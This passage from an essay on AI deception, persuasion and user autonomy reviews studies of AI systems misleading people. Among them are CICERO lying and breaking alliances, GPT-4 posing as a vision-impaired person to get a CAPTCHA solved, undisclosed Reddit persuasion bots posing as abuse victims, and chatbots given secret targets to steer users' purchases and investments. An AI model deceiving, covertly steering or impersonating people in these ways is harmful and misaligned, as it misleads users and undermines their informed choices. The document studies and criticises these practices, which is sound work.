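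Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition is based on what a system regularly does and what that behaviour achieves. One of their examples is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the alliance game *Diplomacy* and tried to train to be honest. When CICERO went offline for ten minutes and another player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. It also planned fake alliances and broke agreements when they stopped helping it to win. This behaviour is much harder to attribute to chance than the remark about a girlfriend, which could be an accidental echo of how people chat.

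A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also leaves intentions out of its definition, but requires that the listener's false belief lead to actions that benefit the system. "Benefit" here has to mean something like a higher score on whatever the developers reward, since a program has no use for money.

Functional definitions can include too much. Park and colleagues count it as a form of deception when a model repeats a popular myth, such as that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, because its training rewarded imitating human text over accuracy. Most people would call this a mistake. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) separates the two by requiring that a deceptive algorithm cause someone to accept a false proposition without itself operating as though the proposition were true. Under this condition, a model that repeats the knuckle myth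 to everyone, and plans as though it were true, is only mistaken. An assistant that tells one traveller that hotel A is noisy, and then recommends A to another who wants quiet, is deceiving the first. An auditor with access to enough conversations could tell these cases apart without deciding whether the assistant has beliefs.

The paper adapts its condition from a definition by Ward and colleagues, which it also calls functional. But that definition requires the deceiver to "intentionally" cause the other party's decision, so it reintroduces intention, unless intention can also be understood in terms of behaviour.

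*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* collects several such readings. On one, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none of them was better, given the system's own goals and model of the world. This is hard to apply to language models because we can't directly read their goals or world models. A more practical test, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts. In the hotel example, an investigator could move the commission from B to A. If the assistant then calls B noisy instead of A, its statements about noise were serving the commission.

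The traveller holds the same false belief whether or not the machine intended to deceive, so intention matters less for judging the traveller's understanding than for deciding whom to blame and, if Taylor is right, whether anyone else controlled the decision. A functional definition of deception is good enough for judging understanding, as long as it requires the false belief to serve some goal, since otherwise every error would count as deception.

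### Lies, half-truths, omissions and false identities

The simplest way for an assistant to deceive is to say something false, as Tang and colleagues' chatbot did when it denied being paid to advertise. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a more elaborate case. Participants in four studies named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. A model arguing for the theory could make up evidence to suit the person's doubts. Afterwards, the researchers told participants if the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims.

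An assistant can also mislead with facts. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The assistant says yes and points to lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography. Manufacturers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either produces significant greenhouse gas emissions. A user who looked them up would find that they exist, and might then trust the conclusion more. The hotel assistant could mislead in the same way by reporting that guests complained about noise at hotel A eleven times last year, without adding that the hotel had twenty thousand guests.

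Omission is harder to judge because every answer leaves out most of what could be said. It becomes deceptive when it leaves the user with a false belief that they already had or that the answer invites. When Wu and colleagues' assistants praised a sponsored flight and left out its price, a customer could easily have assumed that the two fares were similar. Over-simplified answers may have the same effect. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) cites a study of people's perceptions by Zhan and colleagues in which such answers were the most frequent deceptive behaviour, at 53.64%. But a short answer may be what the user wanted, so length alone doesn't show whether an answer has deceived anyone.

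Finally, an assistant can deceive people about what it is. Park and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in which the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It posed as a person with a vision disability and persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve the puzzle. The worker's false belief was about who was asking, and it gave the worker a reason to help.

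### Banal deception

In all these examples, someone believes something false and would have wanted to know the truth. The media scholar Simone Natale uses the phrase "banal deception" for a more ordinary kind, which is part of how a technology normally works. Narwane and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots, whose typing dots, sympathetic phrasing and easy conversational manner encourage people to respond as they would to another person. Users also fill gaps in the program's performance with their own social expectations, and so, in Natale's words, "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception".

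This describes something real, but much of it isn't deception in the sense of causing a false belief. A user may know that the typing dots are decoration and enjoy them anyway. Narwane and colleagues also discuss *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, contend that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship and fostered a dependence that discouraged him from seeking help. A person can become dependent on a program while knowing that it is a program, so false belief may not be the main harm alleged in the case.

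The idea is more useful for explaining why covert assistants are hard to notice because, as Donath warned, a friendly manner looks the same in an honest machine and a dishonest one. Narwane and colleagues ask when ordinary assistance becomes deception, and suggest that auditors follow conversations over time instead of inspecting single screens. One plausible answer is that it becomes deception when a user relies on the assistant's manner as evidence, for instance by taking a warm tone as a sign that nobody is paying for the advice.

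### Two tests for a mistaken identity

Some false beliefs are harmless. A passenger who wants to go to Oxford, and wrongly believes that the train continues to Manchester afterwards, still gets to Oxford. If the train is actually going to Cambridge, the passenger's mistake defeats the purpose of boarding it. Marchegiani's essay *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, which received an honourable mention in a 2024 Oxford prize for practical ethics, uses these cases to ask which false beliefs reduce a person's autonomy, and sets out two tests.

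Under the intention test, a false belief or ignorance about a fact reduces a person's autonomy in a decision if they have to be right about that fact for their choice to match their intention. The materiality test comes from the law of informed consent, particularly the 2015 British ruling *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Under this test, a false belief about a fact reduces autonomy if a reasonable person in the same position would take the fact into account when making the decision.

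Marchegiani first applies the two tests to the "hi mum" scam, in which a stranger texts a parent, pretending to be their child and asking for money to get home. The parent intends to protect the child but pays a thief, so the false belief breaks the link between action and intention. Any reasonable person would also want to know who was asking. Marchegiani then turns to Smith, who reports a spam post through a website's help chat without realising that an AI runs the chat. She patiently answers questions about how she uses the site, and is polite out of concern for the feelings of a human employee who isn't there. In deciding what to disclose, she also assumes that the listener will forget details and use some discretion. A reasonable person would want to know that neither assumption holds. Marchegiani concludes that the false belief passes both tests, and so undermines Smith's autonomy in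 the conversation.

The conclusion seems right about what Smith disclosed, but broader than the argument supports. Both tests apply to one decision at a time. Smith also decided to report the post, intending only to have it removed. If the program removes it, her mistake about the program's identity has not stopped the report from achieving its purpose.

The evidence on materiality has a similar gap. Marchegiani cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which undisclosed chatbots sold a product as well as experienced workers did, while disclosure cut sales by 80%. The result shows that customers take identity into account, but it doesn't establish that reasonable customers would, since some may have turned down a good offer because they disliked bots. Still, people are entitled to choose whom they deal with, and a seller who hides the chatbot's identity to keep the sale evidently believes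 that it matters to them.

The two tests can give different results when the assistant hides its sponsor instead of its identity. Suppose the traveller wants the quietest hotel, the assistant recommends B because of the commission, and B happens to be the quietest. The traveller's action matches their intention, so the assistant passes the intention test. It fails the materiality test because a reasonable traveller would want to know about the commission when deciding how far to trust the recommendation. Materiality is the better test for covert assistants, since a hidden aim affects how much weight the advice deserves even when the advice is good.

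### The Zurich experiment

In 2025, members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users, learned that some of the accounts arguing with them were AIs run by researchers at the University of Zurich. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta".

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. It selected new posts that a model could answer without knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last hundred posts and comments. The third treatment used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.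 For each post, the system wrote sixteen replies, and a model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winning reply for harmful content, and it was posted after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

Between November 2024 and March 2025 the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that were later deleted and analysed the remaining 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's expert users (those with at least thirty deltas). According to the draft, no user raised concerns that an AI had written the comments.

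The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because it sets the best of sixteen drafts against every human reply. More than half of the posts also dropped out, and if unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete theirs, the rates are too high. Knowing the poster's background made almost no difference. Assuming equal groups, the personalised and generic treatments differed by about two posts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since provided stronger evidence that AI can out-argue people. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

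The Zurich experiment cannot show how much the concealment contributed, because none of the accounts disclosed that they were AI. Perhaps the replies would have won nearly as many deltas under an honest label. An argument that unequal pay breeds resentment among teachers is equally good whoever makes it. But according to the forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Such statements work as testimony and give a reader reason to think again only if somebody really had the experience, so here the false identity passes both of Marchegiani's tests. The forum also banned AI-generated comments, which is good evidence that its members considered AI authorship material to whether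 they would take part at all.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rule, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, because it manipulated people without their consent. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are talking to one another. The university told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

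Responsibility for the approval was unclear. Swissinfo reports that the university's ethics committee reviewed four planned studies in April 2024, and that only this one involved AI bots. The committee told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions are not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers then decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

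The claim that such research needs unsuspecting subjects is only partly convincing. People can consent to being deceived at some point in a study without knowing how, and get a full explanation afterwards. People who know they are in a study may behave differently, which the Zurich researchers wanted to avoid, but their subjects never had the chance to refuse.

Concealing persuasion does not guarantee that it works. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the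 single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. The stealth chatbot may have had few chances to persuade because it argued only when the topic came up. A shopping assistant wouldn't have this problem, since its users raise the topic themselves. Users of the stealth chatbot were still mistaken about what it was doing, even if their political views stayed the same.

### What happens when the advice is false

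Danry and colleagues measured how much deceptive explanations shift beliefs. They showed 589 people twenty true and false news headlines each and asked them to rate every headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then gave its verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written to support it. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than false verdicts alone or honest explanations did.

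The effect sizes come from the 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues). A false verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The comparison with honest explanations is less secure. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't become much more doubtful when an honest system agrees, so a deceptive system may cause bigger changes partly because it pushes people away from their initial beliefs.

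In that experiment people read one short message about each headline. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser that they can talk to. Students answered thirty questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For each student, the adviser was either always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer.

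| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Switched: adviser always right so far | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure about the fifth question | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, unsure about the fifth question | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students confident and correct about the fifth question | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
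| 3: students confident and correct about the fifth question | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The third experiment had 420 participants, some of whom received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Hints changed 17% of answers, compared with 42% for conversations.

Without feedback, being constantly wrong did not reduce the adviser's influence. Even students who were on average 95% confident of a correct answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser had been wrong in every earlier conversation. The ten-point gap in its favour over the reliable adviser could easily be chance. The questions were deliberately tricky, and the participants were psychology undergraduates with nothing at stake, so these rates probably overstate what would happen with a familiar purchase. But assistants are most useful on matters that people know little about, where feedback often comes late or never,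 as when a traveller books B and never finds out how quiet A was.

Feedback helped people see that an adviser was unreliable, but not why. In the first experiment, students rated the constantly wrong adviser 5.7 out of 7 for having made honest errors and 5.9 for having been told to mislead them. Honest error and deliberate deception call for different precautions. Someone who suspects honest error can ask the assistant to check its work, but an assistant with a hidden aim will only give another answer that serves that aim.

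### Sound reasoning from false premises

These results suggest that deception mostly leaves people's ability to reason intact. Danry and colleagues compared explanations that would support the verdict if true with explanations that would not support it even if true. For false headlines, people found the second kind less convincing. They were apparently checking whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and they caught some of the cases where it didn't, but they couldn't check whether the premises were true.

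This would also explain why reflective people were no safer. Scores on a test of resisting a tempting first answer made no significant difference to how far a deceptive verdict or explanation moved people. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Jones and colleagues did find that people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, so habits of thought may offer some protection in a conversation, where there is more to question. But people who reason carefully from a false premise will usually still reach a wrong conclusion, as the traveller who believed the 60% figure did.

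People do get worse at one part of competence, judging how well their own thinking is going. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students' average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, but their accuracy didn't improve (it went from 51% to 47%).

Deception can likewise leave the user's options unchanged. If the assistant falsely says that Hotel A is full, the traveller could still book it at the same price, but no longer knows this. It seems more accurate to call this a loss of understanding than a loss of options, because telling the traveller the truth would be enough to correct it. Coercion differs because a traveller who learns the truth about a fee still has to pay it.

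### The objection from ordinary ignorance

If missing facts reduce autonomy, it may seem that nobody has ever made an autonomous decision. People marry, take jobs and book hotels without knowing most of what will determine how things turn out. A critic could conclude that a covert assistant adds only a little to what people already don't know.

Materiality answers much of this. Marchegiani, like Faden and Beauchamp, does not ask people to know every detail, and the materiality test excludes most details. A reasonable traveller cares whether a commission affects the ranking, but does not care who supplied the hotel's carpets or need to know how the ranking program works internally. A fact can also be material without changing the decision. If the assistant said that A's chance of noise was 30%, when it is really 10%, A would still be worth 79 to the traveller against 70 for B, and the traveller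 would still book it. But they would consider the risk of noise when deciding, and the false figure would lead them to give it the wrong weight.

But materiality cannot distinguish deception from bad luck. Suppose builders start drilling beside hotel A on the morning the traveller arrives, and nobody could have known they would. A reasonable person would take the drilling into account, so the test implies that the booking was less than fully autonomous, even though nobody misled anyone. Most ordinary decisions meet Faden and Beauchamp's threshold of substantial understanding, but the threshold still doesn't explain why a lie about noise is worse than unforeseen drilling.

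The covert assistant's errors differ from ordinary ignorance partly because they all favour B. Ordinary ignorance makes people overestimate some hotels and underestimate others, so over many bookings the mistakes partly cancel out. People can also guard against ordinary ignorance by reading reviews, choosing a refundable rate or asking someone who knows. A traveller who gets the reviews, rates and advice from the assistant is relying on the source of the error to correct it. The assistant could also have prevented the mistake with one true sentence, whereas nobody could have warned the traveller about the drill.

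The reasonable person is also a limited guide because real users care about things that a reasonable stranger would ignore. The *Montgomery* ruling allowed for this by also counting as material anything the doctor should have known this particular patient would take into account. Marchegiani leaves out that half of the rule as irrelevant to undisclosed identity. But it is highly relevant to an assistant that keeps notes on its user, because the assistant may know more about a person's concerns than most doctors do. If a traveller told it in March that they will not stay anywhere with staff on strike, a picket line outside hotel B is material to that traveller in June.

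## Persuasion and the user's independent judgement

An assistant can steer its user without saying anything false. Persuasion uses neither deception nor coercion, so the traveller still has true beliefs about both hotels and can still book the same rooms at the usual price. Persuasion therefore seems to leave the traveller's understanding and adequate options intact, but it may reduce their independence. How much it does so depends on how the persuasion works.

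### Reasons, trades, nudges and fears

Suppose the assistant is trying to persuade the traveller to book hotel B. It could mention that B is two minutes from the station and that the traveller's train gets in at midnight. The traveller can check the distance on a map, decide how much a short walk matters, and still book hotel A. This is rational persuasion, and it succeeds only if the traveller judges the reason to be good.

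The assistant could also offer a trade, such as 25 off B's price in return for an email address that the traveller doesn't mind sharing, which makes B worth 95 against A's 93. This doesn't interfere with the traveller's judgement, as long as the terms are clear and the hotel keeps to them. But a trade that benefits both sides may still not be the traveller's best option. Suppose a third hotel, C, is worth 97 and pays no commission. If the assistant mentions B's discount but not C, the traveller ends up 2 better off than with A, but 2 worse off than with honest advice.

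A nudge changes how the options are presented without improving the offer or giving a reason. Besides listing B first, the assistant could say that one in ten of A's guests slept badly rather than that nine in ten slept well. The two descriptions are equivalent, but people often react to them differently.

Some persuasion uses a fear or habit that the assistant has learned about. Suppose the traveller once mentioned being robbed abroad, and the assistant now brings up a burglary near A. If burglaries there are frequent, the remark is a good reason to go elsewhere, and alarm is sensible. But if it was the only burglary in ten years, it is weak evidence of risk, and the assistant mentions it only because it will frighten this traveller. An appeal to emotion is therefore manipulative only when the emotion is out of proportion to the facts.

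### Rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) proposes definitions that developers could apply to a model's output. Output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what users do, believe or prefer by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change these by exploiting biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information, in ways that probably damage the person's decision-making. The paper uses "persuasion" to cover both, and counts deception as a type of manipulation.

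They also take a distinction from the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby. Some manipulation bypasses reason, because the person is not aware of it and so never evaluates it. Putting B at the top of a list usually works this way. Other manipulation counters reason by stirring up a fear or desire that the person is aware of but that may contradict their considered judgement. This happens to the traveller who knows that one burglary means little but still can't face hotel A.

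The definitions support a distinction between two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up doing, and rational persuasion can cause it too, as when sound advice about diet leads someone to develop an eating disorder. Process harm comes from the way the influence works, and only manipulation causes it. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm because outcomes vary widely between users. Advice to track calories, for example, may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. A developer cannot foresee every such case but can try to stop a model from exploiting users' biases.

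They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client in the same conversation. They list six mechanisms of persuasion and rank them by the risk of process harm, instead of sorting whole conversations into two classes.

| Mechanism | What an assistant might do | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Pretend to be a person or an expert | Higher |
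| Manipulative strategies | Stir up fear or guilt, invoke social disapproval, make users doubt their sense of reality | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Use a human name or simulate feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flatter users, agree with them, mirror their mood | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | Set a default, add a decoy option, mention only some of the facts | Intermediate |
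| Personalisation | Fit the message to the user's views or personality | Lower |

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the ranking "is not an exact science". Personalisation, its lowest entry, is the most debatable for covert assistants. They defend it with the example of persuading people to take the train, where it makes sense to stress speed to someone in a hurry and low emissions to someone worried about the climate. Even in this seemingly harmless example, the conclusion was fixed before anybody chose the reasons, and an assistant with a hidden aim would proceed in the same way. El-Sayed and colleagues also point out that personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective. For example, an assistant that knows which users are anxious can target them with frightening messages.

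### An adviser that scored points for bad advice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an adviser with a hidden aim could influence people's decisions. PNAS published the final version in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises its figures.

The 233 participants each considered three imaginary situations, either all financial or all emotional, which produced 699 observations. The financial situations were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones were low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. The worse financial options were a suspicious product available only for pre-order,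 an overpriced one with needless features, and a cheap one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The worse emotional options were avoidance, venting without reflection, and self-blame.

Participants gave each of the four options a score out of ten, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns and then scored the options again. The advisers all ran on GPT-4o and received a profile of the participant's personality. The first had instructions to help the user. The second had a secret target among the worse options, and its prompt set a reward of 100 points if the user ended up preferring the target, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. The third had the same secret scoring, plus a list of established psychological tactics.

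The two advisers with secret targets multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial situations and 20 in the emotional ones. According to The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026), participants chose badly "about five to eight times more often", but this confuses odds with frequencies. If 10% of people would choose badly anyway, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by five gives 5 to 9, or about 36% of people, which is less than four times as often.

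The psychological tactics didn't reliably add to the effect, but they seemed to put users off, judging by participants' feedback. The suspicion figures come from the preprint and count people who raised a possible ulterior motive unprompted.

| | Neutral adviser | Secret target | Secret target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called it helpful, emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
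| Suspected a motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Suspected a motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

In the emotional situations, nearly equal numbers of people found the honest adviser and the adviser with only a secret target helpful. In the financial situations, the tactics roughly doubled the number who became suspicious, though only from five people to eleven in groups of about 39. If the pattern is real, a company that wanted to steer its users would do better without the tactics. It would also need no expertise in psychology, since a target and a scoring rule were enough.

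The main limitation is that the choices were hypothetical. Nobody spent money or had to face an angry friend, so participants may have followed advice that they would question in real life. The products also had no brand names, so participants had less knowledge of their own to check the advice against. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, who may include some of the users an assistant could influence most easily. The emotional results also depend on the researchers' judgement of which response was best. Active coping is usually better than avoidance, but someone may have good reasons to avoid a particular friend.

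### Advice about investments

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg at the University of Bayreuth removed the doubt about which option is best. In the experiment they report in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), investors decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. An investor who puts in *x* units each time receives

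$$(x - \text{purchase fee}) \times (1 - \text{final fee}) \times \text{growth}$$

and the growth is the same with either provider. Someone who invests 40 units should therefore compare 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 at A with 34 × 0.97 = 33.0 at B, and choose A. For someone who invests 100 the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. The two providers break even at 66⅔ units. Apart from that point, one of them pays more whatever the market does, so the better choice doesn't depend on the investor's attitude to risk.

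A random draw determined which provider the adviser would promote. In one version, investors talked to a chatbot running GPT-5 mini and didn't know that it had instructions to promote anything. In another, they knew that the chatbot came from a bank and that the participant playing the bank could earn a bonus depending on which provider the investor chose, but they didn't know which choice would earn it. Other investors talked to a person who earned a commission, either a layperson or someone who worked as a financial adviser. A final group got no advice, and 63.7% of them chose the better provider.

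| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Layperson | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The chatbot moved investors further than laypeople did in both directions. Its lead over professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. Knowing about the bank's interest made no measurable difference, perhaps because investors can't tell which way to correct if they don't know which provider the bank favours.

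Skill at the task offered limited protection against persuasion. B was better for investors who put in at least 67 units, and without advice they chose it 87.7% of the time. When a chatbot promoted A, fewer than half chose B. Greubel and colleagues suggest that these investors may have done well unaided partly because they followed a familiar rule of thumb, choosing the lower percentage fee, which happened to favour B. A persuasive case for A could then change their minds, because they didn't know how to defend the correct choice.

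The experiment paid real money, but with average returns, picking the wrong provider cost an investor less than ten pence, while the adviser's bonus was £2.50. Many investors may reasonably have thought that checking the sums was not worth the trouble. Greubel and colleagues' study therefore improves on Sabour and colleagues' mainly because one option was indisputably better and it had a sample of 3,700, and only slightly because the stakes were higher.

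### Shopping for T-shirts

In the online publication ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe a shopping experiment. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some participants used ordinary online search. Others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

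People who used a chatbot spent more than people who used ordinary search. The increase was largest with the customised chatbot, at over a euro on average, and their purchases had no better user ratings. These shoppers also trusted their tool less than the search users did and found the task harder. Distrust evidently doesn't protect people if they have to choose from the products the assistant shows them.

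Zac and Gal identify two ways this happened. Amazon's search favours products that sell well, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. The customised chatbot also described its suggestions in slightly warmer language. For example, it asked a person who wanted a plain black T-shirt whether they wouldn't prefer something "a little more premium". This combined a nudge towards certain products with a weak reason for buying them, and the user would have had trouble telling the two apart.

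The ordinary chatbots also raised spending, although nobody had told them to. A model can favour famous brands, and so raise users' spending, without a sponsor or even an aim behind it. Zac and Gal's evidence of harm is weaker than the Bayreuth evidence because user ratings are a rough measure of quality, and some people enjoy owning a well-known brand. Paying a euro more for a brand one likes is not a mistake in the way that investing with the wrong provider is.

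### Suggestions that come before a judgement

A nudge can also influence people while they are still forming an opinion. In experiments with over 2,500 participants, people used an autocomplete tool while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that biased suggestions moved the writers' own views towards the tool's position without their noticing. The study appeared in *Science Advances* (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

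An autocomplete tool can promote an opinion without arguing for it. It suggests a few words, and the person accepts them as part of their own sentence. People may then find the opinion more convincing because they seem to have written it themselves. If so, the usual advice to weigh arguments carefully is little help, because the writer never sees the suggestion as someone else's argument.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. People with access to its advice almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen. They gave about a third as many correct answers as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled.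 Paying for accuracy and penalising errors made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI.

The fall in correct answers partly reflects the choice of questions, since an AI that is usually right would raise accuracy. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for independence. A traveller who isn't yet sure about either hotel can wait, ask a friend or read reviews, so the assistant isn't the only influence on the decision. A ready answer makes people less likely to do any of these.

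### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most manipulative conversations change people's minds the most, using 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

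Shen and colleagues randomly assigned people to six versions of the assistant. Some versions had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others had neither. The hidden aim was either harmful, such as making a lonely person dependent on the assistant, or benign, such as supporting that person's wellbeing. The assistant either knew the participant's profile or gave generic advice. A person who asked about investing, for example, rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

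The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, which leaves at least three quarters of the variation unexplained.

This fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that tactics added little to the effect of a hidden aim, and the Bayreuth chatbot's instructions likewise contained no persuasion strategies. But the size of a belief change does not measure harm. Shen and colleagues compared the detectors' scores with how far people's beliefs moved in either direction, so someone who moved away from a pushy assistant's view counted the same as someone who moved towards it. A good argument can also change a person's mind a great deal. The result gives reason to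 think that auditors cannot find the most influential conversations by searching for guilt trips and false urgency, but not that manipulation is harmless.

The amount of information a model gives seems to matter more than personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to the prompt up to 27%. Personalisation and model size made less difference. The successful methods worked by getting models to give more information, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

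The Bayreuth transcripts support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Chatbots mentioned the providers' fees in 90.8% of conversations and human advisers did so in 80.5%, while appeals to authority were rare. These differences in subject matter did not explain the chatbots' advantage, but accounting for a rating of each conversation's overall persuasiveness reduced the gap in success from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. However, GPT-5 mini both gave the advice and rated the conversations, so the ratings may be biased towards its own style.

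Evidence on whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive is mixed. The Zurich experiment found nearly equal results with and without it. Shen and colleagues cite debates in which models given a little demographic information were markedly more persuasive than people. They also cite research on political messages in which generic messages were already persuasive and targeting improved on them only inconsistently. A shopping assistant may gain more from a user's profile than a political chatbot does, because the user's budget and travel dates bear directly on what they should buy.

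An adviser can also seem convincing without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it shared more facts and gave its opinion more often. Donations were the same in all three groups. This may be because people have firmer views about giving to charity than about purchase fees and unfamiliar index funds. Sabour and colleagues' participants also kept their original best choice more often in emotional situations than in financial ones. An assistant probably has most influence where users have little knowledge and no settled preference, which is also where they are most likely to ask for help.

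### True reasons chosen for a hidden aim

An assistant that never lies, frightens or flatters might give only true and relevant reasons, but select the ones that favour option B because B pays a commission. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts, which this assistant does, and they hold that rational persuasion does no process harm. But they also list cherry-picking as a way of altering the choice environment, and they consider such alterations manipulative when they exploit biases to hide or distract from the most relevant information.

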